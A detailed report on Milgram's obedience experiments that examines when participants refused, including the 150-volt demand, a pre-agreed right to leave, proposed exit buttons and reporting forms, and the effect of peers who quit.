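# Conditions that raised refusal in obedience-to-authority experiments

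## The experiment and what counts as refusal

The Milgram experiments are a series of obedience studies that the social psychologist Stanley Milgram ran, mostly at Yale University, between August 1961 and May 1962. Volunteers believed they were taking part in research on memory. An experimenter told each of them to give another person electric shocks of rising strength, and kept telling them to do so after that person had demanded to be let out. The shocks were fake. Milgram wanted to know when volunteers would stop, and in the best-known version most never did. He then varied the arrangement many times, for instance by moving the victim closer or sending the experimenter out of the room. The share of participants who continued to the end ranged from 1 in 40 to 37 in 40.

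### The procedure

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) described the first version of the experiment, and *Obedience to Authority* (Milgram, 1974) gave his full account of the series. Milgram looked for participants in and around New Haven, Yale's home city. Yale undergraduates would have been easier to get, but they were too alike and might have heard about the study from one another. A newspaper advertisement for a study of memory and learning brought only 296 replies, so Milgram also wrote to several thousand people from the telephone directory, about 12 percent of whom answered. All but one of the conditions (versions of the experiment) used men. They were postal clerks, teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers, mostly between 20 and 50. Each received $4 plus 50 cents for carfare, and the experimenter told them the money was theirs for coming, whatever happened afterwards.

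At the laboratory the participant met two men. One, a 31-year-old biology teacher in a grey technician's coat, played the experimenter, with an impassive and rather stern manner. The other, a 47-year-old accountant, was a confederate, who posed as a fellow volunteer but followed the researchers' script. The experimenter explained that scientists knew very little about how punishment affects learning, and that one volunteer would be the teacher and the other the learner. The two volunteers drew slips of paper for the roles. Both slips were marked "Teacher", so the participant always got that role.

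The experimenter then strapped the learner into a chair in the next room while the participant watched, and attached an electrode to the learner's wrist. When the learner asked about the shocks, the experimenter replied that they could be extremely painful but would cause "no permanent tissue damage".

Back in the main room, the participant read out pairs of words, such as "blue box" and "nice day". He then tested the learner by reading the first word of a pair and four possible second words, and the learner pressed one of four switches to answer. The learner's answers followed a fixed list, with about three wrong for each right one. For every wrong answer, the participant had to announce a voltage and press a switch on a shock generator, going one switch higher each time. The generator had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Labels ran from "Slight Shock" up to "Danger: Severe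 Shock", and the last two switches were marked only XXX. Each participant first took a real 45-volt shock on his own wrist, which helped convince him that the machine worked. He also gave seven shocks, up to 105 volts, on a practice list before the main series started again at 15 volts.

In the pilot studies the learner at first made no sound, and nearly everyone continued to the last switch on the shock board regardless of its labels. This left Milgram with almost no variation to measure, so he added protests, first mild and then vehement, until participants began to stop at different points. Russell (2011), in *Milgram's Obedience to Authority experiments*, traced these adjustments through Milgram's unpublished papers and found that Milgram continued them until he was confident that the first official run would give a high completion rate. Because Milgram adjusted the procedure in this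 way, differences between conditions that share it are more informative than the famous completion rate itself.

In the first (remote) condition, the participant could not hear the learner's voice. In the second (voice-feedback) condition, the participant heard the learner's tape-recorded complaints through the wall. The voice-feedback condition is the baseline for the comparisons that follow.

| Shock | Remote condition | Voice-feedback condition (baseline) |
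|---|---|---|
| 75 to 105 volts | Silence | A small grunt at each shock |
| 120 volts | Silence | Shouts that the shocks are becoming painful |
| 150 volts | Silence | Demands to be let out: "I refuse to go on!" |
| 180 volts | Silence | Cries that he cannot stand the pain |
| 270 volts | Silence | An agonised scream |
| 300 volts | Pounds on the wall; his answers stop | Shouts that he will give no more answers |
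| 315 volts | Pounds again | Screams, and repeats that he is no longer taking part |
| 330 volts | Silence from here on | A last scream, then silence |

When the learner stopped answering, the experimenter told the participant to wait a few seconds, treat the silence as a wrong answer and go on to the next switch. Milgram later wrote a harsher script, first used in the coronary trouble condition, in which the learner mentions a slight heart condition before the start and complains about his heart at 150, 195 and 330 volts. In *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram calls this script the standard for later experiments. It made no visible difference to the number of participants who went to 450 volts, which was 26 of 40.

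Whenever a participant hesitated or said he wanted to stop, the experimenter responded with scripted prods in a fixed order. He began with "Please continue" or "Please go on". If that failed, he said "The experiment requires that you continue". His third prod called it "absolutely essential" to continue, and his fourth was "You have no other choice, you must go on." At the next sign of reluctance, he started again from the first prod. He also had replies for two specific concerns. If a participant asked about lasting injury, he repeated that the shocks did no permanent damage. If a participant objected that the learner wanted to stop, he said they must go on "whether the learner likes it or not".

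The session ended if a participant still refused after the fourth prod. Otherwise, the experimenter stopped it after the participant had given the 450-volt shock three times.

The experimenter did not always keep to this script. In *‘The last possible resort’*, Gibson (2013) identified three sessions in the archive's audio recordings of the baseline condition in which the experimenter responded to an attempt to quit by leaving the room, apparently to speak to the learner. He then returned and assured the participant that the learner was willing or able to continue. Milgram never mentioned this tactic in print and seems to have dropped it in later conditions. It may have prevented one or two refusals in the baseline.

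### The first results

The remote condition was the first official run and the first that Milgram published. Of its 40 participants, 26 went to the highest shock, 450 volts. That share, called the obedience rate, was 65 percent. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, where the learner first pounds on the wall. Five men stopped after 300 volts, four after 315, two after 330, and one each after 345, 360 and 375. In the baseline condition, 25 of 40 went to the end, or 62.5 percent, so audible protests changed the total by one person. The two results are easy to confuse because *The Perils of Obedience*, a magazine article by Milgram, gives the 25 as the result of "the first experiment".

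Hardly anyone had expected figures like these. Milgram described the set-up to a group of psychiatrists, who predicted that most people would go no further than 150 volts, when the learner first demands his release. They thought that about 4 percent would reach 300 volts and about one person in a thousand 450. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, put the baseline result at 500 times the psychiatrists' estimate. Fourteen psychology students in their last year at Yale did little better. Their guesses for the share who would finish ran from 0 to 3 percent and averaged 1.2, against the 65 percent of the remote condition. Milgram also asked 110 people what they themselves would do, and every one of them expected to break off. He allowed that people who only hear a description are far removed from the situation, and that its details are hard to convey. That may explain part of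 the gap, but the observers who watched sessions through a one-way mirror, and knew the procedure well, also kept underestimating how far participants would go. (Whether participants all believed that the shocks were real is a separate problem, and it affects how far one can trust any of these rates.)

### Refusal and its neighbours

*Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* defines obedience as a willingness to meet the demands of a legitimate authority, even when they conflict with one's own values. Participants can instead resolve that conflict by refusing, which means openly quitting before the highest shock despite being told to go on.

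Milgram scored each participant by the strongest shock he gave, from 0 for someone who would not press even the first switch to 30 for someone who pressed the last. Anyone who stopped before the thirtieth level was "defiant", and anyone who gave all thirty shocks was "obedient". The level at which a participant finally refused is his break-off point. The two categories are coarse, because a man who stopped at 375 volts, after 25 shocks, counts as defiant just as much as one who stopped at 150. Saying no does not count as refusal if the participant continues after a prod, however many times this happens.

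Jan Rensaleer (the names in Milgram's book are invented) was an industrial engineer who took part in the baseline condition. At 255 volts he pushed his chair back from the generator and said that he could not continue. The experimenter went through the prods and finally told him that he had no other choice. Rensaleer answered, "I do have a choice", and the session ended.

A participant's reasons for stopping do not affect his score. In the proximity condition, where the learner sat in the same room, a professor of Old Testament stopped after 150 volts and said he was now taking orders from the learner. Milgram thought the man had switched authorities more than he had disobeyed. The professor still counts as a refuser because he ended the session against the experimenter's instructions.

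Three other kinds of behaviour look like refusal and are not.

**Protest while continuing.** Fred Prozi, an unemployed man of about fifty in the coronary trouble condition, said at 180 volts that he was not going to kill the man in there. He asked who would take responsibility, and continued once the experimenter accepted it. Later he begged the experimenter to check on the learner, who he thought might be dead, but he gave every shock up to 450 volts. Milgram called this dissent. He thought it could be the first step towards a break with the experimenter, or could relieve enough strain for the participant to keep going. Counting protests is therefore a poor way to estimate refusals.

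**Covert non-compliance** means seeming to follow orders while secretly departing from them. In the no experimenter condition, the experimenter left the laboratory and gave his orders by telephone. Some participants assured him that they were raising the voltage as instructed while they kept pressing the lowest switch. As far as they knew, this spared the learner a good deal of pain, but they hid it from the experimenter and did not challenge his authority. Weaker forms occurred with the experimenter in the room. Elinor Rosenblum, a housewife in the women condition, stressed the right answer as she read the options aloud and said afterwards that she had tried to press the switch very lightly. She still counts as obedient because she gave the 450-volt shock three times.

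Stopping does not count as refusal when the experimenter orders it. In the conflicting instructions condition, the experimenter called a halt after 150 volts, saying that the learner was reacting unusually badly. The learner insisted on going on, saying that a friend of his had finished the series and it would be unmanly to give up. All 20 participants stopped. This spared the learner, as Rensaleer's refusal had, but these participants were obeying the experimenter. Haslam and colleagues left this condition out of their pooled analysis because going on to 450 volts would have been the disobedient act.

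### Twenty-three conditions

Haslam and colleagues worked from Milgram's notes in the Yale archive and counted 23 conditions with 780 participants. Each condition had either 20 or 40 participants, so one person changes the obedience rate by five percentage points in the smaller ones. Milgram's 1974 book covers 18 of the conditions. It leaves out, among others, the intimate relationships condition, in which the learner was a friend or relative of the participant. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, a study from October 2025, reports 24 conditions. The numbering in Milgram's notes also goes up to 24, but he gave number 21 to predictions by psychiatrists and laypeople, which involved no shocks.

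The condition numbers are even more confusing, because the archive follows the order in which Milgram ran the conditions and the book uses a different order. Condition 7 in the book has the experimenter on the telephone, while in the archive it has two other teachers, both confederates, who defy the experimenter. This report therefore refers to the conditions by name, usually using the names Haslam and colleagues give them.

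### Ethical limits on repeating it

Milgram's first paper contained most of the evidence for the case against him. Participants sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen of the 40 men in the remote condition had fits of nervous laughter, and three had what Milgram called uncontrollable seizures, one so violent that the staff had to stop the session. Milgram had deceived all of them about the study's purpose and the shocks. Yale had no review board at the time and did not require informed consent. Participants signed a waiver releasing the university from legal claims, and Haslam and colleagues describe the participants' consent as "uninformed".

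The prods also conflict with current research ethics, which gives participants the right to withdraw whenever they like. An experimenter who tells them they have no other choice denies them that right. Participants who went to 450 volts then had to live with knowing they had done so. Milgram arranged a friendly meeting with the unharmed learner after each session and later sent a written report. But by his own account, the least that every participant was told on the day was that the learner had received no dangerous shocks, which is weaker than being told there had been no shocks.

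Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, judged that the controversy had made direct studies of this kind impossible, and used an immersive virtual environment instead. Other researchers have run partial replications, which keep the core of the procedure but shorten or soften it. One way to shorten it is to end the session around 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be released and before the screaming starts. Nobody in such a study reaches 450 volts, so the researchers have to estimate who would have finished from what people do at 150.

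## The points at which participants stopped

Many participants who refused stopped at the same few points along the 30 switches, when they suddenly had a better reason to quit than one switch earlier. An exit point is a moment like this, when stopping becomes easier to justify or to carry out.

The victim can create a stopping point by changing what he claims, for instance by withdrawing his consent. People can also agree on a right to leave before they begin, so that anyone who later invokes it is only asking the others to keep their word. Or the organisers can provide a channel for stopping or reporting, such as a button, a complaints form or, for an AI system, a permitted way to end a task. In most of Milgram's conditions the learner's claim changed partway through, and in one of them he had reserved a right to leave. Milgram never gave participants a channel, so the evidence on channels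 comes from elsewhere.

### The demand at 150 volts

*Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Packer, 2008) pooled eight conditions in which the learner protested aloud and the experimenter ordered participants to continue. Four were the baseline, proximity, coronary trouble and women conditions. The others were the touch condition, where the participant had to hold the learner's hand on a shock plate; the different actors condition, with a new experimenter and learner; the learner's proviso condition, where the learner had reserved the right to leave; and the Bridgeport condition, which Milgram ran in a rundown office building with no visible link to Yale. Obedience rates in these conditions ranged from 30 to 65 percent. By Haslam and colleagues' counts, exactly half of the 320 participants refused to finish.

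In all eight conditions, participants were most likely to refuse at 150 volts, when the learner first demands his release. Miller, in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)*, quotes figures showing that 36.88 percent of those who refused did so at 150 volts and 10.63 percent, the next largest group, at 315 volts. These percentages correspond to 59 and 17 of the 160 people who refused, so 101 stopped at a point other than 150 volts.

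Packer also compared the conditions and found that where fewer participants finished, more had stopped at 150 volts. He found no such relation at any other voltage. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because those who stopped at 150 volts are a large part of all who refused, so the two numbers would tend to rise together anyway. In the touch condition, which had the lowest obedience of the eight, 150 volts is also when the learner takes his hand off the plate and the experimenter orders the participant to force it back. Some of those who stopped there may have been refusing to use force.

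The learner's cries grow worse up to 330 volts, but Packer found no matching rise in refusals. *Historical Psychology and the Milgram Paradigm* (Navarick, 2012) gives the baseline figures. Nobody stopped at 75 or 120 volts, when the learner had only expressed pain. Of the 40 participants, five stopped at 150 volts, one at 180, one at 300, three at 315, none at 330, one at 345 and four at other voltages. Most of those who passed 150 volts went on to the end, which is why the psychologist Jerry Burger could stop his later partial replication at 150.

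The learner's pain may still have influenced participants' decisions to stop. The participants who found his suffering hardest to bear may have left at the first good opportunity. Those still pressing switches at 330 volts had already continued through a dozen protests, so the group that heard each new scream was more compliant than the group that heard the one before.

### Rights, novelty or distress

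Packer suggests that participants who stopped at 150 volts thought the learner's right to end the experiment overrode the experimenter's orders. Up to that point the learner was a volunteer, and pain was part of what he had agreed to. Milgram had already listed this consent among the reasons for high obedience. The learner had come of his own accord and agreed "without qualification", so he seemed to owe the experimenter something. Participants who continued after 150 volts were shocking someone who no longer consented. The smaller peak at 315 volts fits this reading too, because the learner had just refused to give any more answers and now repeated that he was no longer taking part.

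A simpler explanation is that the first demand may jolt people in a way that the fifth does not, because it is new. The remote condition gives this some support. The learner never mentioned consent, yet nine of the 14 participants who refused did so when he pounded on the wall, at 300 or 315 volts. But he also stopped answering at 300 volts, and Milgram thought that participants could take his answers up to then as a sign that he was still willing to "play the game". So even in this condition, the first protest coincided with what looked like a withdrawal of consent.

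Newness alone cannot explain the peak at 150 volts, since the first grunt and the first complaint of pain were also new and nobody in the baseline stopped at either. Explicit talk of rights does not seem to explain it either. In the harsher script, as the textbook publisher Macmillan reprints it, the learner shouts "You can't hold me here" at 300 volts and "You have no right to hold me here" at 330, but neither voltage produced anything like the peak at 150. A defender of Packer's reading could fairly answer that the learner can withdraw his consent only once, and that everything he shouts later repeats that withdrawal. Milgram's data cannot separate the two explanations, because the learner's first demand and his withdrawal of consent are the same sentence. Separating them would require a script in which the learner asks for something small early on, such as a pause, and withdraws his consent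 later.

In the 1980s the Dutch psychologists Wim Meeus and Quinten Raaijmakers had participants give a job applicant a test and make 15 scripted, disparaging remarks about his answers. The applicant, a confederate, first asked them to stop after the eighth remark. In the version where the experimenter was absent, Navarick's percentages imply that 14 of 22 participants withdrew: five at the eighth remark, four at the ninth, three at the tenth and two at the twelfth. Withdrawals therefore began with the request, even though it came halfway through the series, later than in Milgram's script. With the experimenter present, almost 92 percent made every remark, so a request to stop may have very little effect while the authority is in the room.

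In the virtual-reality version by Slater and colleagues, the learner first demanded release after the ninth of 20 shocks. According to Navarick, only one of 24 participants quit then, and most of those who quit did so near the end. Participants knew that this learner was a computer character with no real consent to withdraw, so the lack of a peak in quitting at the first demand is consistent with Packer's reading. Navarick instead attributes it to stress rising too slowly for participants to be ready to act when the demand came.

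Navarick's broader claim is that participants quit to escape their own distress and not to help the learner. In his account, distress first becomes attached to the whole procedure, then some event prompts a choice, and the participant weighs relief now against relief later. His formula can be put in words:

value of quitting now = (relief now − cost of confronting the experimenter) − (relief at the end ÷ time left + value of finishing)

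As the session nears its end, the relief of finishing counts for more and quitting becomes less attractive. This agrees with the results of the remote condition, where nobody refused after 375 volts. The formula also implies that people would quit sooner if they expected a longer session. Navarick proposes testing this but does not report a test.

His main evidence for selfish motives is an anecdote. The psychologist Philip Zimbardo once asked Milgram whether any participant who quit had then gone to help the learner or asked the experimenter to do so, and Milgram replied, "Not one, not ever!" The story is second-hand, and an obvious alternative explanation is that quitting ended the shocks, so the learner was no longer in danger from the participant. Some of those who refused also said they did so because of the learner. One man in the remote condition said he would like to continue but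 could not do that to a man, and told the experimenter to take back his cheque. Distress may well have driven people to quit, but much of it was about the learner.

### A right to leave agreed in advance

If the learner's right to stop is what counts, stating that right beforehand should strengthen it. Milgram tried this in the learner's proviso condition. Before the shocks began, the learner said in front of the participant that he had a heart condition and would take part only if the experimenter let him out when he asked. When he asked to be let out at 150 volts, the experimenter told the participant to ignore him and go on.

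Sixteen of the 40 participants went to 450 volts. Whether the proviso lowered that number depends on the comparison:

| Condition | Went to 450 volts (of 40) |
|---|---|
| Learner's proviso | 16 |
| Bridgeport | 19 |
| Different actors | 20 |
| Baseline | 25 |
| Coronary trouble | 26 |

Ten more of the 40 participants refused with the proviso than in the coronary trouble condition, but Milgram had changed the actors since then. With the new pair, obedience fell to 20 of 40 without any proviso. If the same pair acted in the proviso condition, 20 is the fairer comparison, and the difference is only four people. The 95 percent confidence interval for that difference runs from a 32-point fall in obedience to a 12-point rise. In their pooled analysis, Haslam and colleagues coded the proviso as a separate factor, "rights expression". It was not among the eight factors they found to influence obedience,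 but they had only this one condition to judge it by.

A small effect would weaken Packer's reading but not refute it. Participants may already have believed that a volunteer could leave whenever he liked, in which case they would have learned nothing new from the proviso. The participant also only overheard the learner's bargain with the experimenter, and when the experimenter broke it, nobody had made the participant responsible for enforcing it.

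### Small steps and early protest

The 15-volt steps help to explain why participants needed an exit point. The first shock is so weak that hardly anyone would object to it, and each later one is only slightly stronger than the one before. Whoever stops has to explain, at least to himself, why this shock is wrong when the last one was acceptable. If he has no good answer, stopping means admitting that he should have stopped earlier. Each shock therefore commits the participant further and makes the next one harder to refuse. The psychologist Steven Gilbert made this argument in 1981, and Packer drew on the same idea to explain why those who passed 150 volts tended to continue. The learner's demand interrupts the sequence because it adds a difference between two consecutive shocks besides the extra 15 volts.

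This account is persuasive, but Milgram never tested it. None of his 23 conditions used larger steps or started at a high voltage. Other experiments suggest that gradual escalation is neither necessary nor sufficient for high obedience. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010), in *Defying unjust authority*, ordered participants to make increasingly hostile comments to another person each time that person failed a trial, and only 30 percent followed the commands to the end. In later work, discussed below, most students complied with a single unethical request that had no build-up. These tasks differ from Milgram's in many other ways, so the results are evidence only against the claim that small steps fully explain obedience.

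If commitment does build with each shock, how early a participant starts to resist should matter. The social psychologists Andre Modigliani and François Rochat examined this in 1995, using audio recordings from the Bridgeport condition, where 21 of 40 participants refused. They sorted what participants said to the experimenter into six categories of increasing opposition. Navarick reports that the earlier a participant made a remark in one of the three strongest categories, the more likely he was to refuse eventually.

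The result concerns whether people refused at all, not how soon, and it doesn't establish the cause. An early protest may have made refusal easier, because the participant had fewer shocks to disown and had already stated his objection. Or people who were going to refuse anyway may have spoken up sooner. Modigliani and Rochat took the remarks as a sign of rising tension, and thought that participants mainly wanted to change or escape an unpleasant situation. On that view, the protest itself may have had no effect. To test this, an experiment would have to prompt randomly chosen participants to object early and see whether they quit more often than the rest.

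### Ross's button

Nearly all of Milgram's participants objected at some point, and many continued after saying they would not. The social psychologist Lee Ross concluded in 1988 that the experiments had less to do with destructive obedience than with "ineffective and indecisive disobedience". Milgram had given participants no set way to quit, so each had to invent one in front of an experimenter who would not accept it. Ross thought obedience would have been much lower if participants could have withdrawn by pressing a button.

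A button that ended the session would let a participant who has just heard the learner demand to be released, at 150 volts, leave by standing firm once. In the actual procedure, he has to repeat his objection after every prod until the experimenter runs out of them. If he gives in to any prod, he stays in the experiment and has to start again from the first one when he next objects.

The button would also remove a reason for delay. The economist George Akerlof argued in 1991 that participants procrastinated because a confrontation seems much more unpleasant when it is about to happen than when it is one shock away, so at every switch it seems better to quit at the next one. In Navarick's formula, the button reduces the unpleasantness of confronting the experimenter to almost nothing.

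But participants who saw a visible button would also learn that the organisers expected some people to quit and regarded this as acceptable, which is close to the opposite of "You have no other choice". If refusals rose, it would be hard to know whether people stopped because quitting was easier or because it seemed to be allowed. A button would also have little effect on participants who had no wish to stop, and Milgram noted that some stayed calm throughout.

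In a similar experiment without a victim, published in 2009, Navarick instructed students to keep choosing a schedule that gave them a brief reward followed by a long wait, when a better schedule was available. They could leave at any time by tapping a desk bell. More students left after two trials than at any other point, so those who quit tended to do so early. One would expect this if quitting was easy, but enduring boredom is a much weaker test of obedience than hearing a man scream in front of a stern experimenter.

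A massacre in the Second World War suggests that an open offer to withdraw may not be enough. In July 1942 the commander of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit in occupied Poland, assembled almost 500 men and told them that they were to murder the Jewish civilians of Józefów. He added that any of the older men could step out, and 10 or 12 did. The historian Christopher Browning, whose account Navarick uses, estimates that 10 to 20 percent of the men in the firing squads quit later, most of them after killing at least one person. The officers let them go. More men therefore quit after the killing began than accepted the offer beforehand. At the next massacre, at Lomazy, the commanders made no such offer, and nobody who began shooting asked to stop. But the missing offer may have made little difference, because the commanders had also placed the men farther from their victims and shortened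 their turns, and those who quit at Józefów had faced intense pressure from their comrades.

### A form and a mailbox

Piero Bocchiaro and colleagues came closer to a direct test in a Dutch study published in 2012, in which participants could report the authority to someone above him. An experimenter asked university students to write a message persuading others to join a sensory deprivation study. He made clear that the sensory deprivation study was dangerous and that he meant to hide this from anyone who signed up. The students also had a form from a research ethics committee, and those who thought the study broke the ethical rules listed on it could tick a box and drop the form in a mailbox.

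Of 149 students, 77 percent complied, 14 percent refused and 9 percent reported the experimenter. The researchers had excluded another 11 who were suspicious of the set-up. When they asked a separate group of 138 what they would do, only 4 percent expected to comply. Personality measures did not distinguish those who complied from those who refused or reported.

Reporting by form let students avoid arguing with the experimenter, which was the obstacle Ross wanted to remove, but fewer than one in ten used the form. It still left them to decide what to say when the experimenter asked for the message, which Ross's button would not. There was also no victim in the next room to make the matter urgent.

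*On the dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017) reports a study at the University of Palermo that used almost the same request, but it describes no reporting channel. There, 21 of 100 students refused, compared with the 23 percent who refused or reported in the Netherlands. Most of the people who used the channel may therefore have objected even without it. The comparison is rough, because the studies took place in different countries and students were not randomly assigned to have the reporting form or not.

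The Palermo students faced few of the obstacles to refusing that Milgram's participants did. They had signed a consent form saying they could leave at any time and keep their money. The experimenter left them alone for two minutes to think, used no series of prods and ended the session at once if they refused. Even so, 79 percent wrote the message, and none of them slipped in a warning. Of another 100 students who only read a description of the situation, 86 said they would refuse. Lack of a way out therefore cannot explain why many of the students complied. Some may not have seen the request as something to resist. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo allow that students may have thought they were doing the experimenter a favour, and that asking people what they would do hints that something is wrong.

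Two other groups in Palermo refused more often. In one, a professor first asked the student to support a false complaint against a colleague, and the experimenter made his own request only after the student had refused the professor. Forty-two percent then refused the experimenter as well, twice the usual share. This figure excludes five students who had agreed to the professor's request, but it would still be about 40 percent if all five had been included and had obeyed the experimenter. Commitment seems to have favoured refusal here, as students who had said no once found it easier to say it again. In the other group, the experimenter added that whoever wrote the message would also have to attend a series of long meetings, and 59 percent refused. One of them said that the sensory deprivation research was useful and valuable, and that the meetings were the only reason for refusing.

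## Peers who refuse

In most of Milgram's conditions, the participant was the only teacher. He had never seen anyone refuse the experimenter, so he could not know whether quitting was common or what the experimenter would do about it. In the group pressure to disobey condition, he sat with two other teachers who quit one after the other. By Haslam and colleagues' counts, only 4 of the 40 participants went on to 450 volts, the lowest rate of any condition in which the experimenter ordered every increase.

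### How the two teachers left

Four people arrived for what the experimenter called a study of "collective teaching and punishment". Three of them were confederates. A rigged draw made one confederate the learner, the other two Teachers 1 and 2, and the participant Teacher 3. All three teachers sat in front of the shock generator. Teacher 1 read out the word pairs, Teacher 2 told the learner whether his answers were right, and the participant gave the shocks.

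The confederates followed orders through the 150-volt shock, when the learner first demands his release. Teacher 1 then told the experimenter he did not want to continue because of the learner's complaints. The experimenter insisted, but Teacher 1 got up and sat in another part of the room. The experimenter told the remaining two to continue and assigned the reading to the participant, who was already giving the shocks.

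Four shocks later, after 210 volts, Teacher 2 refused too. The experimenter ordered him to continue, but Teacher 2 went to sit in the opposite corner. He said he would answer any questions but was "not willing to shock that man against his will". The participant was now alone at the generator, with both refusers still in the room, and the experimenter told him it was essential to complete the experiment.

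In this condition, 36 of the 40 participants refused. Milgram compares this with 14 refusals among participants without peers, the number in each of his remote and coronary trouble conditions. In the baseline, 15 refused. By either comparison, more than 20 of the participants who refused would probably have obeyed without peers.

Milgram quotes later interviews with participants, some of whom refused when one of the other two teachers left or soon after. One man quit with Teacher 1 and said he had already been thinking about quitting. Another stopped after 165 volts, the first shock after that departure. Three of the quoted remarks come from participants who stopped after 210 volts, when Teacher 2 left. One man went on alone to 315 volts and thought the other two should have continued a little further, though he did not blame them.

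Six remarks can only illustrate the pattern. The refusals after 210 volts are better evidence of the peers' influence than those after 150. At 150 volts, Teacher 1 leaves just as the learner demands his release, and some participants quit at that point even when there are no peers. At 210 volts, the learner makes no new kind of protest, so the main change is that Teacher 2 has left.

Most of the 36 participants who refused denied that their peers had been the critical factor, and only four clearly acknowledged it. Some of them must have been mistaken, because at least 19 denied it, and only about 15 would have refused if the peers had made no difference. Milgram thought that people who follow their peers generally say they made up their own minds, because nobody gave them an order they could point to, while people who obey an authority say they had no choice.

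### Peers who urged obedience

Milgram was originally interested in the opposite kind of group pressure. In the early 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch had asked people to match the lengths of lines after hearing several confederates give the same wrong answer, and many went along with the group. Milgram wondered whether a group could also push someone into hurting another person. In the group pressure to obey condition, two confederate teachers urged the participant to follow the experimenter's directions. In the group choice condition, the experimenter did not order any increase, and each of the three teachers proposed a shock level instead. The confederates spoke first and always proposed an increase, but the lowest proposal counted, so the participant could keep the shocks low by naming a lower level.

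| Condition | What the two peers did | Experimenter ordered each increase | Went to 450 volts (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No peers | Yes | 25 |
| Group pressure to disobey | Quit after 150 and 210 volts | Yes | 4 |
| Group pressure to obey | Urged the participant to obey | Yes | 29 |
| Group choice | Always proposed a stronger shock | No | 7 |

When peers urged obedience, four more people obeyed than in the baseline condition. The 95 percent confidence interval for that difference runs from a 10-point fall in obedience to a 30-point rise, so these peers may have had no effect. For the peers who quit, the interval is a fall of 35 to 70 points. In their pooled analysis, Haslam and colleagues also found a reliable effect of pressure to disobey but not of pressure to obey.

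Refusing peers had a larger effect than obedient peers partly because more participants obeyed than refused in the baseline, which left more people for refusing peers to influence. But refusing peers also seem to have influenced a larger share of those people, 21 of a possible 25, compared with 4 of a possible 15 for obedient peers.

A more important reason is probably that the experimenter was already telling participants to continue. Two more people saying the same thing added little, and anyone who still refused had a strong enough reason to resist the prods. But most of those who obeyed had objected at some point and were looking for a way to stop. The peers who quit gave them some support for doing so.

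The way the peers applied pressure may also have mattered. Milgram argued that many people would resist a group's open demand to conform, because equals have no right to order each other about. The peers in the pressure to obey condition made such a demand. In the other condition, Teachers 1 and 2 explained their refusal to the experimenter and sat down, without asking anything of the participant. The two conditions therefore differ in whether the peers urged the participant or only set an example, as well as in whether they favored obedience or refusal. Milgram did not try a fairer comparison, which would use either peers who quietly obeyed while the participant gave the shocks or peers who told him to stop while continuing with their own jobs.

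The group choice result suggests that peers cannot easily replace an authority's orders. Two peers called for a stronger shock every time, but 33 of 40 participants did not let the level reach 450 volts. The peers may have had some influence, since the other seven did reach 450 volts, compared with only one of 40 participants who chose the level without peers or orders.

### What a refusing peer supplies

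In *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (1965), Milgram gave seven reasons for the effect of the peers' departures, and he repeated them in his book. Two concern what the participant knows. Defying the experimenter may not have occurred to him, and even if it has, he cannot tell whether refusing would be bizarre or quite common in this laboratory until he sees two people do it.

Peers who refused can hardly have raised refusal mainly by giving participants the idea of stopping, although one participant did say he had not thought of it until the others put it in his mind. Many lone participants told the experimenter that they would not go on and then went on anyway. They had not seen someone hold out against the experimenter's orders until he gave up.

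Milgram thought the peers also confirmed the participant's suspicion that it is wrong to punish a man against his will, even in a psychology experiment. Both peers said aloud that they were quitting because of the learner. One participant praised them for stopping when the victim told them to.

Participants also saw what happened to people who refused. The experimenter argued with Teachers 1 and 2 but left them alone when he failed to persuade them. Lone participants may have feared something worse. In *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (1999), Blass showed students part of Milgram's film, in which Fred Prozi protests but keeps giving shocks, and asked them to rank six explanations for his obedience. One was that prods such as "The experiment requires that you go on" seemed to warn of bad consequences if he stopped. The students ranked this third, statistically level with the experimenter's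 expertise and his right to give orders. Because they were watching a film some 30 years later, their rankings are only weak evidence of what Milgram's participants felt. If the participants did hear a threat in the prods, seeing two people ignore the prods without consequences would have reassured them.

Milgram's next reason is that the refusers stayed in the laboratory, so the participant had to give each further shock in front of two people who disapproved. One man who stopped after 210 volts said he had not wanted to seem callous and cruel to them. This reason fits less well with the word "liberating" in Milgram's title, because the man had yielded to social pressure from the refusers instead of the experimenter, and might have kept obeying if they had gone home.

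Another reason is that the participant alone was responsible for the shocks after the other two teachers had left. While all three shared the work, each could feel only partly responsible. Another condition gives this some support. When a confederate pressed the switches and the participant only read out the word pairs, 37 of 40 participants continued to the end. Milgram also thought that an authority who fails to make people obey loses some of his power over everyone else, and the experimenter had already failed with two teachers by the time he turned to the participant.

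Milgram's list of reasons why peers' refusal led participants to refuse leaves out the disruption of the task. After the second peer quit at 210 volts, the participant had to do the work of three people in a study that was supposed to be about collective teaching. He could reasonably conclude that the session no longer had scientific value, which would have given him less reason to continue even if he had no moral objection to the shocks.

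The design cannot isolate any of these influences, because the same two events produced all of them. Simple variations would help separate them. If the two teachers left because of a telephone call, the participant would be just as alone and as busy, but would have seen nobody refuse. If the refusers left the building, they could no longer watch him. If the experimenter took back their payment, refusing would no longer look free of consequences. Milgram ran none of these versions. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* uses real electric shocks and no cover story, and suggests that others could adapt its method to test the influence of a supporting group. The peers would have to refuse genuinely, because a confederate who pretended to refuse would bring the deception back.

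### Burger's early refuser

Jerry Burger's *Replicating Milgram* (2009) reported a partial replication that included a refusing peer. Elms (2009), who had worked with Milgram on the original experiments, called it the first published attempt at a close replication in the United States in several decades.

To satisfy an ethics board, Burger excluded people who knew about Milgram's experiments and anyone who seemed likely to react badly to stress. He screened them with a series of questions and then a personal interview. According to Miller, the screening removed well over half of the volunteers. Burger also told participants repeatedly that they could leave at any time and keep their $50. Yet the experimenter used all four of Milgram's prods, including "You have no other choice", and Miller wondered which of these contradictory messages participants were supposed to believe.

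Burger's base condition followed the script of Milgram's coronary trouble condition up to 150 volts. Burger ended the session once it was clear whether the participant would go on. Of 40 participants, 28 (70 percent) were ready to continue. In Milgram's condition, 33 of 40 (82.5 percent) continued past 150 volts. With groups of this size, a difference of five people can easily arise by chance.

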